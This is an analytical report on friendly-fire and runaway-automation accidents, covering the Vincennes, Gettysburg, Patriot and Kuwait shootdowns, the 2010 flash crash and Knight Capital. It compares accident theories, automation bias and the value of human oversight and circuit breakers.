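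Commander David Carlson of the Sides, about 18 miles away, also correctly judged that the contact was an airliner, based on its steady climb and the lack of fighter signals. He didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave Rogers better information than the Sides had. This is close to automation bias, since Carlson trusted a machine whose output he could not see over his own correct judgment.

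In one sense, the crew did defer to expertise. Rogers relied on an air-defence officer with five years on the ship. That officer relied on operators he knew, and said afterwards that he had "no reason to doubt them". The mistake was passed up by people who had good reasons to trust each other. Crowe recommended that a senior officer confirm any report that changes the tactical picture just before firing. Glancing at the readout would have taken a second or two, so the crew had time to do it even then.

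### Ding's third explanation

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers his own explanation, software development lifecycle theory, which traces such accidents to the "waterfall" method the American military has usually used to buy software. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and the eventual users try it near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding expects this to cause accidents in several ways: displays confuse people under stress, designers never hear how crews will use the system, and faults that testers find stay in place because it is too late to rework the design.

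Ding tests the theory on the Vincennes, the Patriot batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, the McCain collision and the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. He sets out what each theory implies about who made the decisive choices, when they made them and what triggered the accident. Perrow's theory predicts a novel interaction, the high-reliability view predicts a mistake that a poorly prepared crew fails to contain, and Ding's predicts a foreseeable problem that went unfixed during development. He deliberately picked accidents that other writers use to illustrate the two older theories. The strongest evidence for his own would be a known flaw that came from how the software was developed, added no complexity and could not have been overcome by training.

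Ding's article on the Vincennes draws on the recollections of Matt Jaffe, who was an engineer at RCA, the main Aegis contractor, in the mid-1970s and had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of this kind. Jaffe wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. The Vincennes's displays had no such indicator in 1988. Jaffe also remembers that RCA sent the Navy its written requirements and then got one meeting of a few hours to discuss them. A report by Congress's auditors, based on interviews that ended before the accident, found that Aegis's tests were unrealistic. Sources familiar with a classified version of the report told Ding that the sea trials were unrealistic too, because crews could guess when an attack was coming and from which direction.

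Jaffe's account is one man's memory of an argument he lost, and the accident made him look right. But Crowe provides separate support. After seeing a mock-up of the Aegis displays in 1988, he recommended that engineers look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, which is essentially what Jaffe had asked for. Ding also points out that the 153-page official report refers to Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

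The missing indicator may not have decided the outcome. The operator who kept announcing a descent had a readout that showed the altitude rising, and he might also have overlooked an arrow showing the climb. The crew of the Sides, which did not have Aegis, noticed the climb, though they were not under fire. Ding's theory explains why the correct reading was hard to take in, but the high-reliability view better explains why nobody was required to check it.

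He mostly acknowledges the limits of his method. Several causes overlap in every case, and all the cases are American because he could get interviews and records there. A bigger problem is that most American military software came out of the waterfall process, including software that never contributed to an accident, so three accidents can't show how much the process raises the risk. His only contrasting case is Kabul, where the flight-planning program came from an Air Force software unit called Kessel Run, which had developed it with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the program, the unit put in fixes within 12 hours. But this was a single operation of 17 days, and a failure would have left a plane without a tanker to refuel it, which is less serious than a missile launch.

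### The Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The American Homefront Project (2025) reported that the ship had the latest version of Aegis. A year later, the Navy published its 152-page investigation with names and penalties blacked out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) covers the investigation in detail.

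That evening the carrier's aircraft had attacked the Houthis, the armed group in Yemen that had been firing missiles and drones at ships for more than a year. The Houthis hit back sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the fleet. The reassignment surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges. His ship was in charge of the carrier group's air defence but had taken no part in planning the attack, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

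Nearly everything that should have identified the returning jets was failing. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours. The Gettysburg's IFF equipment had been breaking down on and off for weeks, and the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The crew thought all the friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier. Their system showed the two jets as "unknown", and they took the first for an anti-ship cruise missile.

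The two shots came within about a minute of each other, at around 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time. The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The pilot of the second jet lit the afterburners and waited with a hand on the ejection handle. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the jet after its motor burned out. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet.

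Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had labelled as a missile. But the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear other calls to cease fire. Neither account explains why the ship never fired at the third jet, and no order helped the second escape. In the simple model, a correction time of about five minutes and a firing rate of about one shot a minute would have allowed about five more shots if enough jets had been in the air.

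The Navy's explanation closely matches high-reliability theory. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shooting to too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the other ships. An official complained that their joint exercise lasted two days, so when something failed they had no chance to try it another way. Investigators in 1988 had called Rogers's decision prudent, but those who investigated the Gettysburg found Hodges's decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The Navy had removed Hodges from command within about a month of the shooting.

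### What changed in 36 years

On the Vincennes, the computer had the right altitude and code, but people misread or overlooked them. On the Gettysburg, the system showed friendly jets as unknown, and the crew believed it. No account of the 2024 case mentions a misread altitude. The Navy can now label its own aircraft better than it could in 1988, but once a crew expects every friendly aircraft to have a label, an aircraft without one looks like an enemy. This is more dangerous when a label disappears without an alarm than when the aircraft never had one.

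Other parts of the sequence were much the same in both incidents. Both crews had good reason to expect an attack, and both treated a lack of identification as a sign of danger. Someone nearby recognized that the aircraft were not hostile, Carlson in 1988 and the jets' crews in 2024, but the person deciding whether to fire did not find out in time. So what the Navy learned seems to have changed how this failure happens without preventing it.

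Losing one jet to a friendly ship might be a good record for the Navy, given the pressure its crews were under. More than 30 of its warships had been in sustained combat in the region, and the Houthis had tried to attack its forces more than 200 times since October 2023. But nobody has published how often other crews came close to the same mistake, and Sagan's work on nuclear alarms suggests that we need this number to judge the record.

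The repairs offer some evidence for each theory. The Navy started 15 training initiatives, found that the IFF fault went well beyond cruisers, and has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis software. Officers praised how quickly contractors could now make corrections, which is the sort of improvement Ding hopes for as Aegis moves towards continuous updates. Yet sailors had seen the equipment fail for weeks before the shooting, and reports of the failures did not properly reach their commanders. Some months after the shooting, accounts by the aircrew appeared on social media. The investigators found that the crews were upset because they could not see anyone working to prevent a repeat.

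## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

On both cruisers, a person decided to fire each missile, but the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries can fire without such a decision. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, they shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks, and between the two losses an American fighter attacked a Patriot battery. Armed forces call such mistaken attacks on their own side or allies fratricide.

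A Patriot battery has a radar, a computer control station and several launchers. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the interceptor flies towards a point calculated by the computer, can receive corrections by radio, and tracks the target with its own radar as it gets close. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorize each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

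*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, heard this from one of the contractor's engineers. Safeguard was designed for nuclear war, when almost any risk of a mistaken shot seemed acceptable, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

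When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for crews to engage them manually. Crews reported some close calls with friendly aircraft, but none led to a loss, and Hawley thinks the Army was too pleased with the system after the war. The Army then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

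In 2003 Patriot batteries were assigned to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight clear successes and one probable one.

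### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March (still 22 March in London, so accounts give both dates), a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the pilot began to descend, a Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired. The interceptor killed both airmen.

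Several safeguards had already failed. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world, so an aircraft making an ordinary descent could meet them. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, and some power failures set off no warning in the cockpit. The air force had a procedure for returning without IFF, but an aircrew that didn't know about the fault had no reason to follow it.

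The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they did not have the wider picture of the airspace. This may also explain why nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. One missing shipment may therefore have weakened two checks at once. (If the Tornado's equipment had no power at all, the codes would not have helped.)

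The crew had about a minute to decide. The whole sequence, from classification to destruction, took three minutes, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and if the aircraft had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

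### The F-16

A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot received a warning of the lock, assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile that hit it but hurt nobody. Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with the battery, recalled in an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database that everyone there thought Iraqi mortars were shelling them.

In the simple model, this is one mistaken action provoking another, except that both actions came from the same side. The chain stopped there, perhaps partly because the battery's crew blamed a mortar and so did not look for an aircraft to shoot at.

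Pilots were already wary of Patriots. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from the carrier Kitty Hawk, wrote in his last email home that avoiding them was one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003).

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired again. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The combinations worked like this:

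| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Launchers on standby** | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
| **Launchers ready** | Fires if an operator approves | Fires unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April, White was flying back to his carrier when two batteries near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the report to a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

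Two interceptors were fired, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC report. White radioed that he had seen them launch and tried to evade them, but his father said they destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds. According to Hawley, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and locked on to White's nearby F/A-18. Scharre considers this possible but unproven.

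US Central Command's official finding was instead that operators at both batteries and the command centre had mistaken the F/A-18 itself for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The two versions may be compatible. *Machine Failing* notes that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If this happened near Karbala, White's aircraft helped to produce the false missile. The second battery's report would then not have confirmed the first, because the same interference would have caused both errors, making this a common-mode failure.

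An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the evidence looked much clearer afterwards than it had at the time.

### How well Perrow's theory fits

The loss of the F/A-18 is a good example of a system accident. It was reasonable to use automatic mode against missiles and to keep the launchers on standby as a check after the Tornado was shot down. But with both in place, making the launchers "ready" also allowed the system to fire, which the person who used the word did not intend. The coupling was also tight, because the system left no pause between ready and launch. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode before readying the launchers would have restored that pause.

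The standby rule probably didn't cause the shot, because the system would have fired at the false track without any order if the launchers had been ready all along. This differs from the nuclear cases in which Sagan found that safeguards had created new dangers. However, the rule failed to provide the second check that commanders were counting on, and without it they might have watched the firing mode more closely.

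Scharre classes both shootdowns as normal accidents, while *Machine Failing* finds that the label fits the F/A-18 much better than the Tornado. The military had seen IFF fail in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the fault nor covered it in training. It was therefore foreseeable that Patriot would endanger an aircraft that gave no IFF reply and was descending towards the radar, because the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad. *Machine Failing* blames the Army's software procurement for leaving these known faults in place.

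The contrast is only partial. The Tornado's crew also died because several small failures coincided, including a missing shipment that had nothing to do with the aircraft. The ghost tracks were not entirely new to the Patriot crews, since Riggs described operators wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real. Only the combination of a ghost track with the standby rule seems to have surprised everyone.

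### Automation bias

After the second loss, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer centred on automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of what an automated system reports or recommends. (He also calls it automation misuse.)

By his account, operators gradually stop making checks that seem to add nothing, because the machine is usually right. They have little to do, and people are poor at watching for something that almost never happens. When it does happen, they first have to work out what is going on, which takes longer than if they had been running the engagement by hand. So automation uses up part of the minute that is supposed to be available for human judgment.

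The Army made this worse by encouraging crews to trust the system without question and training them with rote drills, which rewarded them for completing the right steps in the right order. Hawley argues that this made the operators brittle in the same way as the software, able to cope with little beyond the situations they had practised. He concludes that when a crew is poorly trained, a system that people nominally supervise is fully automatic in practice.

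Hawley relies mostly on the official investigations and his own long experience. He also had a stake in the conclusion, because the Army had ignored an unpublished paper he wrote in 1992 warning against reliance on the automatic mode. But he wrote it before the accidents, and a member of the Army's investigating team told him that it had predicted everything that happened. Hawley admits that specialists like him can foresee what kinds of mistakes people will make far better than how many they will make or when.

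It is harder to say how much automation bias mattered in each case. *Machine Failing* argues that even more experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. That is fair if overruling it meant recognizing a Tornado. But if the British board was right that the computer would soon have changed its classification, the crew only needed enough doubt to wait and enough confidence that waiting would not get them killed. On 2 April the people involved did trust a false track, but the fatal mistake was about the system's mode, and even a thoroughly sceptical officer could have made it.

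Hawley wanted Patriot units to behave more like high-reliability organizations and thought they still fell short in 2017. He complained that operators left their jobs before they became proficient. But crews on aircraft carriers, a standard example of high-reliability organizations, also turn over quickly, so turnover cannot be the whole explanation. A likelier explanation is that carrier crews handle real aircraft every day they fly, while a Patriot crew may go years without seeing a real missile.

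### Forty-one thousand flights

The Defense Science Board put the possible encounters between Patriot units and coalition aircraft in the millions, pointing out that the aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign and that some 60 Patriot units were deployed. If every unit had detected every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million encounters (41,000 × 60). The real number is unknown, because no unit detected every flight and a radar may detect the same aircraft many times.

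Suppose that a battery wrongly shoots down a friendly aircraft once in a million encounters. This sounds very safe, but over 2.46 million encounters it gives an average of about 2.5 losses, and the chance of getting through the war without any is only about 9 percent. A system ten times safer would still have roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one loss. (This treats the encounters as independent. In reality, mistakes probably cluster, because the same fault can affect many units.)

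Sources differ on how often Patriot made such mistakes. Scharre gives two of 11 engagements, or 18 percent, counting the two shootdowns and the nine Iraqi missiles. *Machine Failing* gives three of 12, or 25 percent, because it also counts the F-16 incident, in which the battery was the target and no Patriot missile was launched. In all, there were three friendly-fire incidents, and Patriot hit a friendly aircraft two of the 11 times it fired.

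Army investigators called the 18 percent error rate unacceptable, but it was that high largely because Iraq fired so few missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up about 0.2 percent of engagements. The Defense Science Board wrote that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so a crew that saw a missile on its screen had much more reason to doubt it than it would have had in a heavy attack.

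### What held, and what changed

No battery went on shooting after its first mistake. Scharre credits the operators with quickly regaining control and stopping the system. He argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have repeated the Tornado error many times, since another aircraft with a failed IFF would eventually have descended towards a battery. This is plausible, and it supports his case for a human veto as a buffer. But the Tornado was one of a pair and White had a wingman, and both other aircraft survived. Neither the British summary nor Hawley's account shows whether people saved them or the computers never classified them as missiles.

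Commanders also acted between the incidents, with less success. The standby rule was a response to the previous accident, and it did not prevent the next one. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery now needed specific permission for each engagement. This buffer was long enough to prevent mistakes but probably too long for missile defence, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can give permission. Hawley writes that the change in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

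The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions through changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to repair the IFF system, set up safe return corridors for aircraft, and connect the batteries properly to other air defences. It found that a battery could be "very much alone", and that sometimes even the link to its battalion headquarters was weak.

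Giving operators more control is difficult. Hawley complains that automatic mode has few points at which an operator can influence an engagement without taking it over. He still thinks a high level of automation is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive together, because operators who distrust the system too much could be overwhelmed.

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army added oversight to the decision to fire, included similar incidents in its training, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. As of 2017, the Air Force still had to authorize Patriot shots. The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns, but a year later Hawley reported that training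 was not substantially longer, crews still moved on too soon, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

### Kuwait, 2026

On 1 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. SlashGear's *This American Fighter Jet Has Never Lost An In-Air Battle* reported that, according to US Central Command, Kuwaiti air defences had fired by mistake. Many people at first suspected a ground battery, but Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources, reported that a single Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 had shot down all three. The damage seemed to fit small air-to-air missiles better than large ground-launched ones.

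The conditions resembled those of 2003 and those around the Gettysburg in 2024. An Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait, the defenders were on high alert, and the sky was full of aircraft, missiles and drones. Investigators looked into whether IFF had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the American flight routes, and whether the two sides could talk to each other. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the US Congressional Research Service had listed all three aircraft as friendly-fire losses.

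If the account of the lone pilot is right, this was a failure of identification, and automatic fire played no part. The incident also casts some doubt on the idea that requiring a human decision before each shot will stop a mistake from spreading. A person presumably chose to fire at each of the three F-15Es, but nobody corrected the mistake between shots. In Iraq, each Patriot mistake brought down one aircraft.

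## Automated trading: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

In the military cases so far, people usually had at least several seconds between one engagement and the next. Rival automated weapons have rarely, if ever, fought each other faster than that, and armed forces would probably keep the details secret. Financial markets are the closest comparison with a long public record. Competing firms keep their strategies secret and run programs that respond to each other's orders faster than anyone can follow. When something goes wrong, regulators can obtain the order records and publish what they find.

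Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, explain how trading programs affect one another. Each exchange keeps an electronic order book, which records every offer to buy or sell. If offers to buy a share pile up, its price will probably rise, so a program may buy at once and sell a moment later. The fastest programs respond in millionths or billionths of a second. Programs also react to prices in other markets. When the price of a futures contract changes near Chicago, related share prices in New Jersey change within milliseconds, the time the signal takes to get there.

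They see markets as a much more intense version of the nuclear warning systems in Perrow's book, where each side also watches the other and reacts to what it detects. Competition also makes trading faster. *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the Financial System* (Lo, 2017) lists a technological arms race among the unintended consequences of automated finance.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value and rebounded in less than half an hour, with most of the loss coming in under five minutes. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets.

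The regulators traced the crash to one large sale. A mutual fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) names as Waddell & Reed, wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program that was set to sell the contracts automatically at about 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

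High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly, bought many of the first contracts. Their programs soon began selling, largely to each other, passing the same contracts back and forth. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. It increased trading volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. The fund's program set its pace by volume, so it sold faster.

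The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5 percent between 2:41 and 2:45:27. By then, the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The regulators found that "fundamental" traders, those who meant to hold a position for a while, had sold more than 80,000 contracts since 2:32, including the fund's, and bought only about 50,000. Without the fund's 35,000, these traders would probably have bought slightly more than they sold. The fund's sale therefore looks decisive, although some of the other sellers may have been reacting to the fall.

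At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. According to IFM (2011), the pause came exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day. The price then recovered.

Individual shares went through a separate crisis. The New York Stock Exchange's computers were slow to send out data, and many firms' programs stopped trading as a precaution. The delays also diverted orders to Nasdaq, a rival exchange, and overwhelmed its systems. With so many buyers gone, the only bids left for some shares were stub quotes, placeholder offers at prices nobody expects to trade at, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

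### What caused it?

Traders at first suspected that someone had typed the wrong number (a "fat finger" error). The regulators' report gave a different explanation, but the cause remained in dispute.

Regulators and later researchers disagree about how much delayed price data contributed to the crash. Trading firms buy fast data directly from each exchange and check it against a slower public feed that combines data from all the exchanges. If the two differ, a firm's programs may be acting on false prices, so they stop trading. On 6 May the New York Stock Exchange's direct data was late by only about 0.008 seconds on average, but its data for the public feed was more than 20 seconds late for several stocks. The regulators thought the resulting stops did not play "a dominant role". Later researchers, cited by Min and Borch, argue that the stops were a critical part of the crash.

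People also disagreed about whether the fall began in futures or in shares. IFM reports that between 2:45 and 2:50, E-Mini trading volume rose to eight times that of the main fund tracking the same index. Most traders saw this as a clear sign that futures were driving shares. The difference in volume is suggestive, but the fall need not have begun where trading was heaviest.

In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. But he had traded in much the same way on many days when the market did not crash, so his orders can be at most part of the explanation.

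Most of these explanations are compatible. A large sale, false orders, late data and cautious programs might each have done little harm alone, and their combination looks like one of Perrow's system accidents. More than 15,000 traders dealt in the E-Mini during the event, and nobody could have listed all the ways their programs might interact. It is less clear that the crash meets Perrow's strict definition, because a price limit in the fund's program would probably have slowed the fall, and omitting one from a $4.1 billion order looks like an avoidable mistake.

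### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a function it had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case, traces the loss step by step. (Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.)

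Knight's order router filled each customer's order, called the parent, by sending smaller child orders to the exchanges. A function called Power Peg had once done this job, with a counter that stopped it when the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router without testing how this affected Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if activated.

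In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the yes-or-no setting, or flag, that had once switched on Power Peg. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and no second technician checked the work. The flag now switched on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Installing the code in stages did not expose the mistake, because orders for the new programme did not arrive until 1 August.

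At about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's internal systems began sending staff e-mails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 trades a second. Senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account for temporary holdings. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring tool did not display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

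Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because it was the latest change. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

When Knight stopped the orders, it had unwanted holdings worth about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in 74 others. The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed the $2 million limit in about one second. A competitor soon took over the firm. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on how brokers control their access to markets.

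The high-reliability view explains much of this. Nobody checked the installation or read the warnings, and Knight had no plan for an emergency. Knight had also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using artificial data from a weekend test for real quotes on Monday morning, which cost nearly $7.5 million. NORAD had made a similar mistake in 1979. Knight fixed the test-data problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

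Perrow's theory explains why the fault at Knight Capital was so hard to understand. A reused flag connected two functions that nobody thought of as related, and the attempted repair made matters worse, as cutting back the cooling water had at Three Mile Island. But this was hardly a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense, since the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented it.

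### A cascade between firms and a runaway inside one

In the flash crash, most firms' programs worked as their owners intended, and the harm came from how the programs reacted to each other. At Knight, a single faulty system produced errors by itself. In the simple model, the Knight loss depended on the rate of action and the correction time, while the flash crash also depended on how many further actions each action provoked.

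Knight could have ended its accident on its own at any moment by disconnecting its router, but no single trading firm could have ended the flash crash. A firm that stopped trading protected itself but left the market with one fewer potential buyer. Better testing inside each firm would probably have saved Knight but might have done little to prevent the flash crash.

Knight's orders helped move 75 stocks by more than 5 percent, but no market-wide crash followed, even though its unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than the sale that preceded the flash crash. One likely reason is that Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, whereas the fund was selling a single contract that traders everywhere used as a guide to the whole market.

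### How circuit breakers work, and how they misfire

A circuit breaker automatically halts activity when a measurement crosses a set limit. The one that stopped E-Mini trading is designed to interrupt a chain of stop-loss orders, which investors place in advance to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next, and nobody can see how many orders are waiting because they stay hidden until triggered. The exchange's computer pauses trading if a run of these orders would carry the price outside a set range.

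The five-second pause gives traders and their programs time to place new orders, so it can help even though nobody can work out in that time why a market is falling. Similarly, a sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop the deck and have a landing waved off before explaining why.

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, credited the pause with bringing in the buyers who started the recovery. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and prices might have turned anyway once they were low enough to attract bargain hunters, but the timing is hard to dismiss as a coincidence. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators also thought the pause worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

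Min and Borch note that the New York Stock Exchange had already halted some trading that day, with no calming effect. The United States had 13 stock exchanges and more than 40 other trading venues when they wrote, so a halt at one may send orders to others. Regulators strengthened the circuit breakers after the crash.

The new rules caused problems on 24 August 2015, when prices fell steeply at the opening after heavy losses in China. Trading in individual shares and funds was halted more than 1,000 times that day. Many of the halts were in funds that hold a basket of shares. To value such a fund, a trader needs the prices of the shares in it. If some of those shares aren't trading, the trader can't be sure what the fund is worth and may stay away. With fewer traders, the fund's price can jump again and trigger another halt. Each halt made sense for that security, but together the halts deprived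 traders of information they needed to price other securities. This case fits Perrow's distrust of added safety devices well.

Crashes have also continued on other scales. In October 2014 the prices of US Treasury notes soared for six minutes and fell back over the next six for no apparent reason. Studies cited by Min and Borch put the number of very small flash crashes in American markets at about fourteen per trading day, or some 3,500 a year. If these are system accidents, markets provide a rate for them, which Perrow's theory usually lacks. Large crashes are rare by comparison, so nearly all such chain reactions seem to die out by themselves.

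### Both theories inside a trading firm

The main study to apply both theories to automated trading is by the sociologists Min and Borch. Between 2017 and 2020, they and their colleagues held 189 interviews at 141 institutions, with people including traders, brokers, exchange officials and regulators. They looked most closely at Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff whose machine-learning system generated its own trading strategies from data. They interviewed 18 people there, visited three times over a year and a half, and read 324 pages of confidential documents, including incident reports.

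In February 2017, Tyler Capital's staff in London were monitoring its trading server near Chicago over two transatlantic cables, which the network provider had deliberately laid far apart. A ship dragging its anchor cut both, causing a common-mode failure. The server could still trade, but the staff had lost their fast connection for monitoring it.

An automatic system alerted staff at Tyler Capital to the network loss. The head of trading tried a slower monitoring tool provided by the exchange, judged it inadequate, and activated the kill switch, which cancels a firm's outstanding orders. The firm stayed out of the market for about 12 hours until the network was back, then checked its systems and reviewed its response. Tyler Capital had not lost any money on bad trades and used the kill switch only because its staff could not monitor trading closely enough, whereas other firms routinely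 use it to stop heavy losses.

In 2018 the firm hired lawyers to help it simulate a disaster. Its engineers devised a scenario in which the trading strategies interacted badly and set off a market panic while the monitoring was faulty. They had to relax some of the system's controls to make this possible. The lawyers then questioned the staff as a regulator would. They concluded that the protections were extremely strong, but the firm still tightened some monitoring procedures as a result of the exercise.

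Min and Borch see all five high-reliability habits in this behaviour. But the decision to use the kill switch took almost 30 minutes, and Knight collapsed in 45. They acknowledge that a fault that was losing money would probably have brought a quicker response. They also cite Scharre's later argument that an organization cannot provide reliability while a fully autonomous machine is acting, so the machine itself would have to be highly reliable, and that nobody has yet built such a system.

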